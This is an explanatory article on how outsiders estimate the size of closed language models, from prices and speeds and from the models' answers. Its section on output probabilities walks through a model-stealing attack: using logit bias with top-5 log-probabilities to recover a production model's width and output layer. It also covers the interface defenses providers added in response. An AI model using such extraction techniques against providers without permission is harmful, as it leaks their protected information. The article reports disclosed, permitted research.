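Developers of closed models publish their prices, and anyone can time how fast a model generates text. Neither price nor speed depends on benchmark scores, so using them to estimate size avoids the circularity of estimating compute from scores. Both are linked to size because a server has to read a model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, which takes longer for a larger model.

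*Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, is a blackboard lecture that sets out this link in a few equations. The lecturer, Reiner Pope, runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on AI chips at Google. He used the equations to work backwards from public prices to facts that the labs keep secret.

### The time for one step

A server generates text in steps, and at each step it produces one new token for every request in the batch. The chips must do the arithmetic, and they must also read the weights and the earlier conversation from memory. They can do both at once, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. In the notation of jianyuh (2026), in *Token economics*, a set of notes on the lecture, the time is at least max(t_compute, t_mem). In words:

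compute time = 2 × batch size × active parameters ÷ operations per second

memory time = (weights + batch size × context length × bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. The weights term is the total number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Total parameters matter even for a mixture-of-experts model, because different requests use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for one token but may have to load nearly all of its 671 billion for a large batch.

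The other part of the memory time is spent reading the stored context. To generate a token, a model uses its internal representations of every earlier token in the conversation. The server keeps these representations in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

Batching lowers the cost per token because all the requests in a batch share one reading of the weights, though each request still needs its own arithmetic and stored context. For the invented model with 1 trillion total and 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, chips serving one request at a time would read 1 TB to produce a single token. With 3,000 requests in the batch, each token's share of that reading is a third of a gigabyte. Pope says that serving without batching can cost a thousand times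 as much per token.

Larger batches stop helping once arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Pope estimates that this happens at a batch size of about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. The 300 depends on the chips and has changed little between generations. For the invented model, the batch size is 3,000. For DeepSeek-V3, Pope used a ratio of 8 and got about 2,400, but the published parameter counts give a ratio of 18 and a batch size of about 5,400. Pope says companies use two or three times the calculated figure in practice.

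A developer can also choose a smaller batch, which makes each step faster and each token more expensive. Paid fast modes probably work mainly this way. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the price. An analyst might greatly overestimate the model's size from the fast version's price alone, or underestimate it from the speed alone.

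### What a given speed allows

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second for each user, one per step. Each step then takes 10 milliseconds, and the chips can't have read more than their bandwidth allows in that time. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can read about 38 TB a second, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips about 576 TB. The limit on total parameters also depends on how many bytes store each one.

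| Hardware | Most it can read in 10 ms | Limit at 2 bytes per parameter | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 0.38 TB | 190 billion | 380 billion | 770 billion |
| 72-chip Blackwell rack | 5.8 TB | 2.9 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 11.5 trillion |

At the same speed, the newer hardware can run a model 15 times as large. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a developer uses, or how it stores the weights, can't tell whether the size limit is 190 billion parameters or 11.5 trillion.

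These are upper limits, and a real model could be much smaller. The Decoder reports figures that DeepSeek published in 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, whose size is known. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second from servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Such a server can read about 27 TB a second, or 1.3 TB in the time it takes to produce one token, which would allow 1.3 trillion parameters at one byte each. The models actually have about half that many. DeepSeek also spread the experts over many more chips than one server holds, so the correct limit was even higher and less informative.

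The simple limit also leaves out the time chips spend exchanging results. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) adds this delay. In a dense model, the chips typically combine their partial results four times per layer, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Adding chips therefore speeds up reading the weights but slows communication, and beyond some number of chips, the model gets slower.

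For Llama 3 70B, stored at two bytes per parameter on H100 chips, the formula predicts the fastest speed with about 26 chips. Reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds per token, which alone would allow more than 600 tokens a second. Communication between the chips adds 2.6 milliseconds, reducing the speed to about 240. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150, for 90 cents per million tokens. In Erdil's comparison, providers' speeds for two Llama 3 models were within a factor of two of the calculated maximum, and their prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

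That is good agreement, but the calculation started from a known size. Inferring size from speed is harder because the answer depends on how many chips the developer uses. In Erdil's formula, when a developer can use as many chips as it likes and the number of layers is fixed, the shortest possible step time grows with the cube root of the model's size. A model that runs twice as fast could therefore be an eighth of the size. If both models run on the same set of chips and reading the weights takes most of the time, the faster one would be half the size.

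### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil 2024), an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. Erdil argued that the trend toward larger leading models had reversed after GPT-4, although many people expected each new model to be larger than the last. Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

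The evidence for GPT-4o was a large change in both speed and price:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 |

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how fast H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it at various prices. OpenAI would need a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 to serve it comfortably at more than 100 tokens a second and still make a profit at a price of $10. Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, an eighth of which is about 225 billion, and rounded the result to 200 billion. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

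OpenAI has never confirmed the rumor that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. An error in that figure would not necessarily carry over in full to the estimate of GPT-4o's size, because the speed of a hypothetical smaller model depends on its own size, not GPT-4's. But the smaller models presumably keep GPT-4's rumored ratio of active to total parameters. If GPT-4o has a much lower ratio, it could have more total parameters and still be as cheap to run in large batches.

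The estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker because it depends largely on a guess about Anthropic's profit margin. Erdil calculated that a very well optimized server might have run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and broken even at Sonnet's price. He concluded that Sonnet was smaller mainly because he assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, and partly because Sonnet's speed held up in conversations of 100,000 tokens.

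The conclusion that models had shrunk is more reliable than either estimate. Open-weight models with 70 billion and 123 billion parameters already scored better than the original GPT-4 at the time, so a much smaller model could clearly match it. But the shrinkage doesn't necessarily mean that training had become more efficient. Erdil thought that both models had probably learned from larger ones by distillation, and that developers were training small models on much more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends because serving models had become so expensive.

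### The price step at 200,000 tokens

Google charges more for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope used this threshold to estimate how much context the model stores. In Pope's equations, the arithmetic per new token stays nearly constant as a conversation grows, but the time to read the stored context rises. At some length, reading takes longer than arithmetic and the cost begins to climb. Pope assumed that Google set its threshold near that length.

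With a large batch, the time to read the weights is small enough to ignore. Setting the other two times equal and canceling the batch size gives

bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × context length)

where 300 is the same property of the chips as before. With 100 billion active parameters and 200,000 tokens, the result is 1,667 bytes. Pope checked that this was possible. A design that stores eight pairs of vectors with 128 numbers each, and shares them across all its layers, would need 2,048 bytes at one byte per number. Pope called the estimate plausible, if perhaps a little small.

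But the formula has two unknowns. If Gemini has 300 billion active parameters, the same threshold implies 5,000 bytes per token, and the price fits both pairs of numbers equally well.

The threshold also probably doesn't mark the point where costs start to rise. Patel described the increase as 50 percent, but according to Verdent, a software company that quotes Google's price page, only the output price rises by that much, from $12 to $18 per million tokens, while the input price doubles from $2 to $4. Anthropic used the same multipliers for Claude Opus 4.6, also above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI uses them for GPT-5.6 above 272,000. Three companies with different designs and chips would be unlikely to arrive at the same two multipliers from their costs alone, so at least two of them probably followed a competitor.

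The size of the increase also doesn't fit Pope's equations well. Gemini accepts up to 1 million tokens. If memory and compute times are equal at 200,000 tokens, generating a token at 1 million costs five times as much as at 200,000, but Google charges only one and a half times as much. Google could afford that with a high enough profit margin, but then it had no need to put the price threshold where the two times are equal.

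Epoch AI measured how long several models take to begin answering prompts of different lengths. For GPT-5.6, each additional token took longer to process as the prompt grew. For one version, GPT-5.6 Terra, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and 0.22 seconds when it was 1 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the added time stayed constant at 0.13 seconds. The results for Claude Opus 5 were noisier but also consistent with a constant added time.

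These measurements cover reading a prompt, while Pope's calculation covers generating an answer, but they still challenge a simplification in his lecture. Pope left out the arithmetic for attention, which compares each token with earlier ones, and said this arithmetic becomes noticeable only at millions of tokens. In Epoch AI's fitted curve for Terra, the part that grows with the square of the prompt's length accounts for half the length-dependent time at about 690,000 tokens. OpenAI's higher price for long prompts could therefore reflect arithmetic as much as memory.

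The measurements fit the two companies' pricing, since Claude's newer models have a single price up to 1 million tokens. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic and OpenAI have made very different design choices for long prompts. This is useful evidence about architecture, which both companies keep secret, but it doesn't show how large their models are.

### Input prices and output prices

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. A server can process all the tokens of a prompt together, reading the weights once for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic accounts for most of the cost. To generate text, it must read the weights and the stored context again at every step. Patel and Pope concluded from a fivefold price difference that reading memory takes about five times as long as arithmetic during generation. If so, input prices are a better guide to active parameters than output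 prices.

The ratio of input speed to output speed depends on the software as well as the model. One of DeepSeek's servers processed about 73,700 input tokens a second or generated 14,800 output tokens, which matches the fivefold ratio. LMSYS later ran the same model on 96 H100 chips, and its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per server, a ratio of 2.3. Anthropic charges exactly five times as much for output as for input on Sonnet, Opus and Fable, which probably differ in size, so its price ratio looks more like a convention than a measurement.

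The DeepSeek model also shows that estimating a model's size from its price can go far wrong. LMSYS generated output for $0.20 per million tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. At $2 an hour, $0.20 rents an H100 for 360 seconds. At its 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip could do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time, or 7.2 × 10¹¹ per token. Dividing by two operations per parameter gives 360 billion active parameters. The model actually has 37 billion, and the estimate is too high because the chips ran at only about a tenth of their peak speed. Someone who used DeepSeek's official price without knowing its margin would have got about 1.8 trillion, nearly 50 times too many.

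### Overtraining by a factor of 100

Pope's most ambitious deduction is that a model should train on about as many tokens as it later processes for users. A developer spends compute on pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. Training a smaller model for longer costs more at first but saves money on every answer. Pope used a rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, the total is often lowest where the two are equal. He applied it to all three kinds of spending and roughly corrected for how efficiently each one uses the chips.

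Pope guessed that one leading model handles 50 million tokens a second and stays in use for two months. That comes to about 260 trillion tokens, which Pope rounded down to 200 trillion. The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. If the model trained on as many tokens as it handles, it would have trained on 100 times that amount. Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion training tokens for a leading model, but said it was not well sourced.

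Most of the inputs to Pope's two calculations are guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed relative to bandwidth | 300 | Published chip specifications, rounded |
| Length at which memory time passes compute time | 200,000 tokens | Assumed from Google's price list |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Guess |
| Tokens handled by one model | 50 million a second | Guess, from remembered company announcements |
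| Time in use | 2 months | Guess |
| Division of compute | Equal | Rule of thumb |
| Recommended training text | 20 tokens per parameter | Published research |

If the guesses are right, pre-training took 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inputs are too uncertain for an analyst to use this figure to measure an efficiency gain. For example, if the model has 300 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the overtraining falls to 33-fold and the compute rises to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

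The traffic figure is just as hard to check. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts worldwide demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, a twentyfold range. Many of those tokens also take very little compute. When a user sends another message in a long conversation, the server can reuse cached context instead of reprocessing the earlier text. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis report that when their firm used Claude for coding and similar work, input tokens outnumbered output tokens by about 300 to 1 and more than 90 percent of input came from the cache. If Pope's traffic figure includes cached tokens in similar proportions, the calculation overstates serving compute by roughly a factor of ten, and the overtraining would be nearer 10-fold than 100-fold.

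Pope's argument also assumes that developers can predict demand and plan for it. Pope acknowledged that a company should spend less on extra training if it expects a competitor to overtake its model within weeks. The calculation, like other evidence, supports the view that leading models train on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, but it doesn't measure how much more.

### Profit margins

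Pope argued that companies have an incentive to price close to cost, because otherwise a competitor could undercut them. This argument holds much better for open-weight models than for the leading closed ones. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent in the first months of 2026. If so, its serving cost per dollar of revenue fell from 62 cents to less than 30. An analyst who assumed the margin had stayed at 38 percent would have overestimated Anthropic's costs by a factor of two or more.

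Anthropic's accounts give a rough check. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending includes research and training, so Sacra cautions that the ratio does not establish a gross margin. But the ratio does suggest a minimum of about 42 percent, which would have been the third-quarter margin if all the spending had gone to serving customers.

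DeepSeek has published its serving costs. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reports that serving V3 and R1 cost $87,072 a day at assumed rental rates, against $562,027 in theoretical revenue. The list prices were thus about 6.5 times cost, though DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower.

Price cuts are equally ambiguous. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the price of Opus 4.1. A much smaller model would explain the cut, but Nishball and colleagues think better software and newer chips lowered Anthropic's costs so much that its margin on Opus rose despite the lower price. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't distinguish them from the price alone.

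The matching prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that competition can also hide differences in cost. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks AI prices, notes that OpenAI cut Astra's price for cached input by much more than its other prices, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. This could mean that the new model stores less data for each token of context, or that OpenAI wanted to attract customers with long conversations.

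### Chips, software and shortcuts

Even if a developer published its costs, an analyst would need to know how it serves the model to estimate the model's size. Nishball and colleagues report tests that ran DeepSeek-R1 on the same type of Nvidia chip throughout. Without three common software improvements, each chip generated about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the experts over many chips and separating prompt processing from answer generation raised this to about 8,000, and adding multi-token prediction raised it to about 14,000. SemiAnalysis also found that the performance of DeepSeek V4 on AMD's chips improved more than 100-fold in the 26 days after its release because of software work by AMD's engineers.

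Multi-token prediction is a form of speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks the guesses in one step. It undermines the calculation from speed, which assumes one token per step. If a model accepts three tokens per step on average, 100 tokens a second requires only 33 steps, and the chips have 30 milliseconds to read the weights in each step instead of 10. A Blackwell rack could then read about 17 TB per step. At half a byte per parameter, the limit on model size rises to 35 trillion parameters, which is 180 times the 190 billion that the earlier table gives for eight H200s at the same speed under cautious assumptions.

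Storing weights in fewer bytes also makes them faster to read, and newer chips do arithmetic faster at low precision. Nishball and colleagues put the best throughput per chip on a rack of Nvidia's GB300s at 17 times that of an H100 when both use 8-bit arithmetic, and 32 times when the GB300 uses 4-bit. Each GB300 costs only about 70 percent more to own and run than an H100, so the cost of serving the same model could fall 10-fold at 8-bit or 19-fold at 4-bit. Developers of closed models rarely disclose which precision they use.

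Sparse attention cuts the time spent reading stored context, because generating each new token uses only part of it. DeepSeek has published a sparse attention design, and Pope said it was hard to know what the closed labs use. A model with sparse attention can be larger than one with full attention and still match its speed and price in long conversations. An analyst can reduce this problem by using short prompts, as Erdil did for GPT-4o, since the weights then account for most of the memory that the chips read.

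The type of chip is often the largest unknown. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro generates 108.6 tokens a second and is a mixture-of-experts model. At one byte per parameter, that speed would limit it to about 350 billion parameters on eight H200s, or 5.3 trillion on a Blackwell rack. But Google has its own chips, which it has long connected in much larger groups than Nvidia's older eight-chip servers, so neither limit may apply. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with chips that Amazon designed. Rental prices change too, and Nishball and colleagues found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 40 percent since October 2025.

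### A regression of size on price

Another approach is to look for a statistical relationship between price and size, without analyzing the engineering. In June 2026, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, compared prices and parameter counts in a public dataset of about 276 models. They fitted a power law, in which price rises as some power of size, and used it in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their input prices.

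The correlation between input price and size was 0.38 for models from 2024, 0.55 for 2025 and 0.80 for 2026. The researchers suggest that prices have come to reflect size more closely, but note that a change in the mix of models could also have raised the correlation. The fitted curves explain about half the variation on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.45 to 0.58 depending on the year.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Published range |
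|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2–12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10–530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5–38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | 17 trillion | 5–54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | 46 trillion | 14–150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 | 144,560 trillion | 20,302–1,029,328 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues accept that their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro is probably wrong and say its price is outside the range where their method works. Several other estimates are also hard to believe. GPT-5.2 is estimated to be more than six times as large as GPT-5.4 despite its lower price, only because the two models fall in different calendar years and so on different curves. At one byte per parameter, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would need 46 TB of memory, while Patel puts a Blackwell rack at 10 to 20 TB. Reading that much memory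 would be slow even across several racks.

Part of the problem is that the researchers predicted price from size and then inverted the curve, which exaggerates differences in size when the fit is loose. The published estimates imply that size rises with about the square of price for 2026 and the cube for 2025. Predicting size from price directly would multiply those exponents by R², giving about 1.2 and 1.4. GPT-5.2 Pro would then come out about 30 times as large as GPT-5.2, instead of 1,900 times.

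A better regression would still have to rely on open-weight models, which usually sell at close to cost. It would therefore overestimate the size of a closed model with a high margin, because the margin raises the price. An analyst who used the inflated sizes to estimate efficiency would mistake high margins for inefficient methods. The paper also doesn't separate total from active parameters, though the two affect price differently.

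## Inferring model size from a model's answers

A model's price and speed depend on its developer's chips, software and profit margin. Its answers depend on these much less, so some researchers look for signs of size in the answers. In 2024 two groups used the probabilities behind OpenAI's outputs to work out an internal dimension of several closed models, and the models' developers then restricted their interfaces. Other researchers test a model's memory by asking it for obscure facts or for the next word in a famous book.

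### Width from output probabilities

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's *width*. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the list by a large table of parameters, its output layer, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × g

Here g is the internal list of h numbers, W is the output layer, and z is the list of scores. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the width h of a large model is typically several thousand.

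Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this mismatch reveals the width, h. Each list of scores is computed from only h numbers, so the lists can vary in only h independent ways. If a model had a width of 2, the lists from two prompts would normally be enough to build the list for any other prompt as a weighted sum. For a real model, an outsider collects the scores for thousands of prompts and counts how many lists are independent of the others. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, then stops. Because rounding errors prevent an exact match, the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the first h directions.

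This gave the correct width to within one for five of six open-weight models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

OpenAI's interface did not return the full list of scores. It gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. A large bias B pushes token i into the top five, where an outsider can compare it with a reference token R:

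z_i − z_R = y_i − B − y_R

The y values are the log-probabilities the interface returns. The researchers repeated this for the whole vocabulary and recovered every token's score relative to the reference token, which is enough to count the dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. They measured widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models, and 1,536 for babbage-002. Each measurement cost one or two dollars. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole output layer of ada and babbage, apart from a change of coordinates that no output can reveal. The other two models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of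 about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Outsiders rarely recover a hidden number this precisely, and developers rarely confirm the result. But a model's width is only loosely related to its size. LLaMA 65B is twice as wide as LLaMA 7B (8,192 versus 4,096) but has about nine times as many parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can also gain parameters by adding experts, without becoming wider. The width estimated for GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore fit either a dense model of about 7 billion parameters or a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

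Researchers have not found a way to extend the method to the rest of the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that this is because very different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In a small artificial network, Khilar could change 87.5 percent of the 2,048 parameters in one inner table without affecting any output.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. A provider can remove the bias option or prevent its use with log-probabilities. Adding noise to the scores is a weaker defense. In Khilar's experiments, noise about as large as the scores themselves made the recovered output layer less accurate, but the width estimate was still correct. A provider can also add false dimensions to the output layer, as Carlini and colleagues did to make GPT-2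 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. Because of this, outsiders could not fully trust a new measurement even if the old interface came back.

Finlayson and colleagues had hoped providers would leave the interface open, because customers could use the same information to detect unannounced changes to a model. Their argument was reasonable, since outsiders can infer little about how a model was trained from its width.

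### Facts that a model has to store

Outsiders without access to a model's probabilities can still estimate its size by asking it questions. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can recall the year a small museum opened only if it stored that year in its parameters during training. Knowledge probes therefore test recall of obscure facts. A better training method might help a small model reason like a large one, but it should do much less to help the small model store more facts.

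*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year from a 500-year period takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Larger models can therefore hold more facts, and they tend to remember more of the facts that appear rarely in their training text.

At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 of Li's questions would fit into a few thousand parameters, so the storage limit does not directly give a useful minimum size. But the questions are a sample, and a model that answers many of them correctly has presumably stored a very large number of equally obscure facts. That inference fails if the developer chose unusual training data or if the questions themselves got into the training text.

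### From 1,400 questions to 9.7 trillion parameters

Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, published his test in April 2026. It has seven difficulty tiers of 200 questions each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's specialty and one piece of evidence for it, such as a paper or an employer. Li added the other 97 mostly by hand. One of the easiest questions asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, ends.

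Each question's tier depended on which of six reference models answered it correctly. A question went into tier 5, for example, if Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about 1 trillion parameters, answered it correctly and a model with 235 billion parameters did not. Tier 6 contains questions that Kimi K2.5 missed and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer.

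A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 point, so that guessing did not pay. A model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores. Li then fitted a line to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

Here A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Every tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points to the score. The line explained 92 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.917). When he left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.59, and 88 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 3.

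To estimate the size of a closed model, he inverted the formula:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent, which gives an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. One extra percentage point in the score would raise the estimate by 17 percent. The GPT-5.5 estimate circulated widely online, along with estimates of 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 720 billion for GPT-4o.

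### Negative scores and faulty questions

Two researchers soon reran Li's code, checked his questions, and found two problems that greatly affected the results. One was that the code replaced negative scores with zero, though Li wrote that he had kept them. A model should get a negative score for a tier if it guesses wrongly on most of that tier's questions.

Raising negative scores to zero matters because small models guess wrongly more often. Suppose that in a hard tier a small model gets 10 percent of the questions right and 70 percent wrong, and refuses the rest, while a large model gets 40 percent right and 20 percent wrong. Their scores are −60 and +20, a difference of 80 points. If the code raises the small model's score to zero, the difference shrinks to 20 points. The fitted line is then flatter, so each extra point implies a larger increase in size.

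The other problem was the quality of the questions. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong. The worst group was the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 of which used a name shared by at least two scientists with 50 or more citations each. Another 45 questions came from Wikidata and used names that several things shared. The researchers also found two handwritten questions with disputed or outdated answers, one of them about the highest mountain in Bangladesh. They did not have time to check every answer, so there are probably more faulty questions. Li took all the questions in the hardest tiers from his two most error-prone sources.

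After both corrections, a tenfold increase in size was worth about 28 points instead of 14.7. Under the original line, a model scoring 10 points above the level expected at 1 trillion parameters would have 4.8 trillion. Under the corrected line it would have 2.3 trillion. The closed models' own scores also changed, and most of the largest estimates fell by much more than half:

| Model | Original estimate (trillions) | Corrected estimate (trillions) | 90% range after correction |
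|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 4.7 | 0.8–26.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.3–8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 0.2–8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.2–7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.2–6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.1–3.8 |

Li left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his main results because he had used it to choose the tier 6 questions, which made its score too high.

The corrections also nearly eliminated the differences between the leading models. GPT-5.5 originally appeared to be 2.4 times as large as GPT-5, which Li took as a sign that OpenAI had moved to a larger model. After the corrections, it appeared only 10 percent larger, a difference far smaller than the error range.

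The corrected figures may not be closer to the truth. The line without the floor fits the open-weight models less well, with an R² of 0.815. One reader objected that no scoring rule is correct in itself, so a rule that fits better should be preferred. The two researchers presented the figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the estimate depended too much on the analyst's choices, and did not claim to know the model's size.

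### Li's reply

Li accepted the criticism. He said he had used AI agents to produce the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, partly to test the agents, and had published without any review. He also recalculated the estimates under different scoring choices, and the table gives the resulting sizes in trillions of parameters. These calculations include the faulty questions, so the fall from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion for GPT-5.5 comes only from changing the floor. Both figures are for GPT-5.5 without the extra reasoning that gave 9.7 trillion.

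| Models in the fit | Points lost for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 open-weight | 0 | No effect | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| All 89 open-weight | 0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 26.7 |
| All 89 open-weight | 0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| All 89 open-weight | 1 | Yes (original) | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 40.8 |
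| All 89 open-weight | 1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0 | No effect | 0.673 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.5 | Yes | 0.777 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 26.9 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 0.5 | No | 0.826 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 1 | Yes | 0.792 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 33.2 |
| 37 mixture-of-experts | 1 | No | 0.802 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

The estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. With only the Wikidata questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was estimated at about 163 trillion. Li concluded that he should have published a range instead of a single number, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

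He originally chose his settings to maximize R² on the open-weight models, but the table shows that the resulting estimate depends on which of those models are included. The best fit to all 89 models gives 8.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, while the best fit to the mixture-of-experts models, which leading closed models probably resemble more closely, gives 4.2 trillion.

In a later revision, Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, cleaned up the questions and used 93 open-weight models. Without the penalty, no score can be negative, so there is no longer a choice to make about the floor. The new estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7. Each has a 90 percent range of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

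The simpler rule is harder to manipulate, but it treats a refusal as ignorance. This especially affects Claude models, which often decline to answer when unsure. In the revision, GPT-4.1 appears to be four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. With a 2-point penalty for each wrong answer, Opus appears slightly larger. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the revised line, that would make it less than a twentieth of the size. But Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model, so most of the apparent difference in size probably reflects a change in when the model declines to answer.

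### Why the good fit was misleading

The 89 models differed in size by a factor of more than 10,000. An error of a factor of 3 is small compared with that range, so a line can have an R² of 0.917 and still give a poor estimate of one model's size. Leaving out one model at a time was also an easier test than estimating the size of GPT-5.5. Most of the omitted models had others of similar size on both sides, whereas the original estimate for GPT-5.5 was six times the size of the largest open-weight model. Li acknowledges that very few models above 1 trillion parameters determine the upper end of the line.

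The problem is clearest in tier 6, where the scores of open-weight models barely changed with size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 1 percent. That is partly because Li filled the tier with questions that a large open-weight model had already missed. GPT-5.5 scored 43 percent, and the open-weight results don't indicate how large a model must be to do that. The formula still counts those points like any others. If GPT-5.5 had also scored 1 percent in tier 6, its estimated size would have been 3.8 trillion parameters instead of 9.7 trillion.

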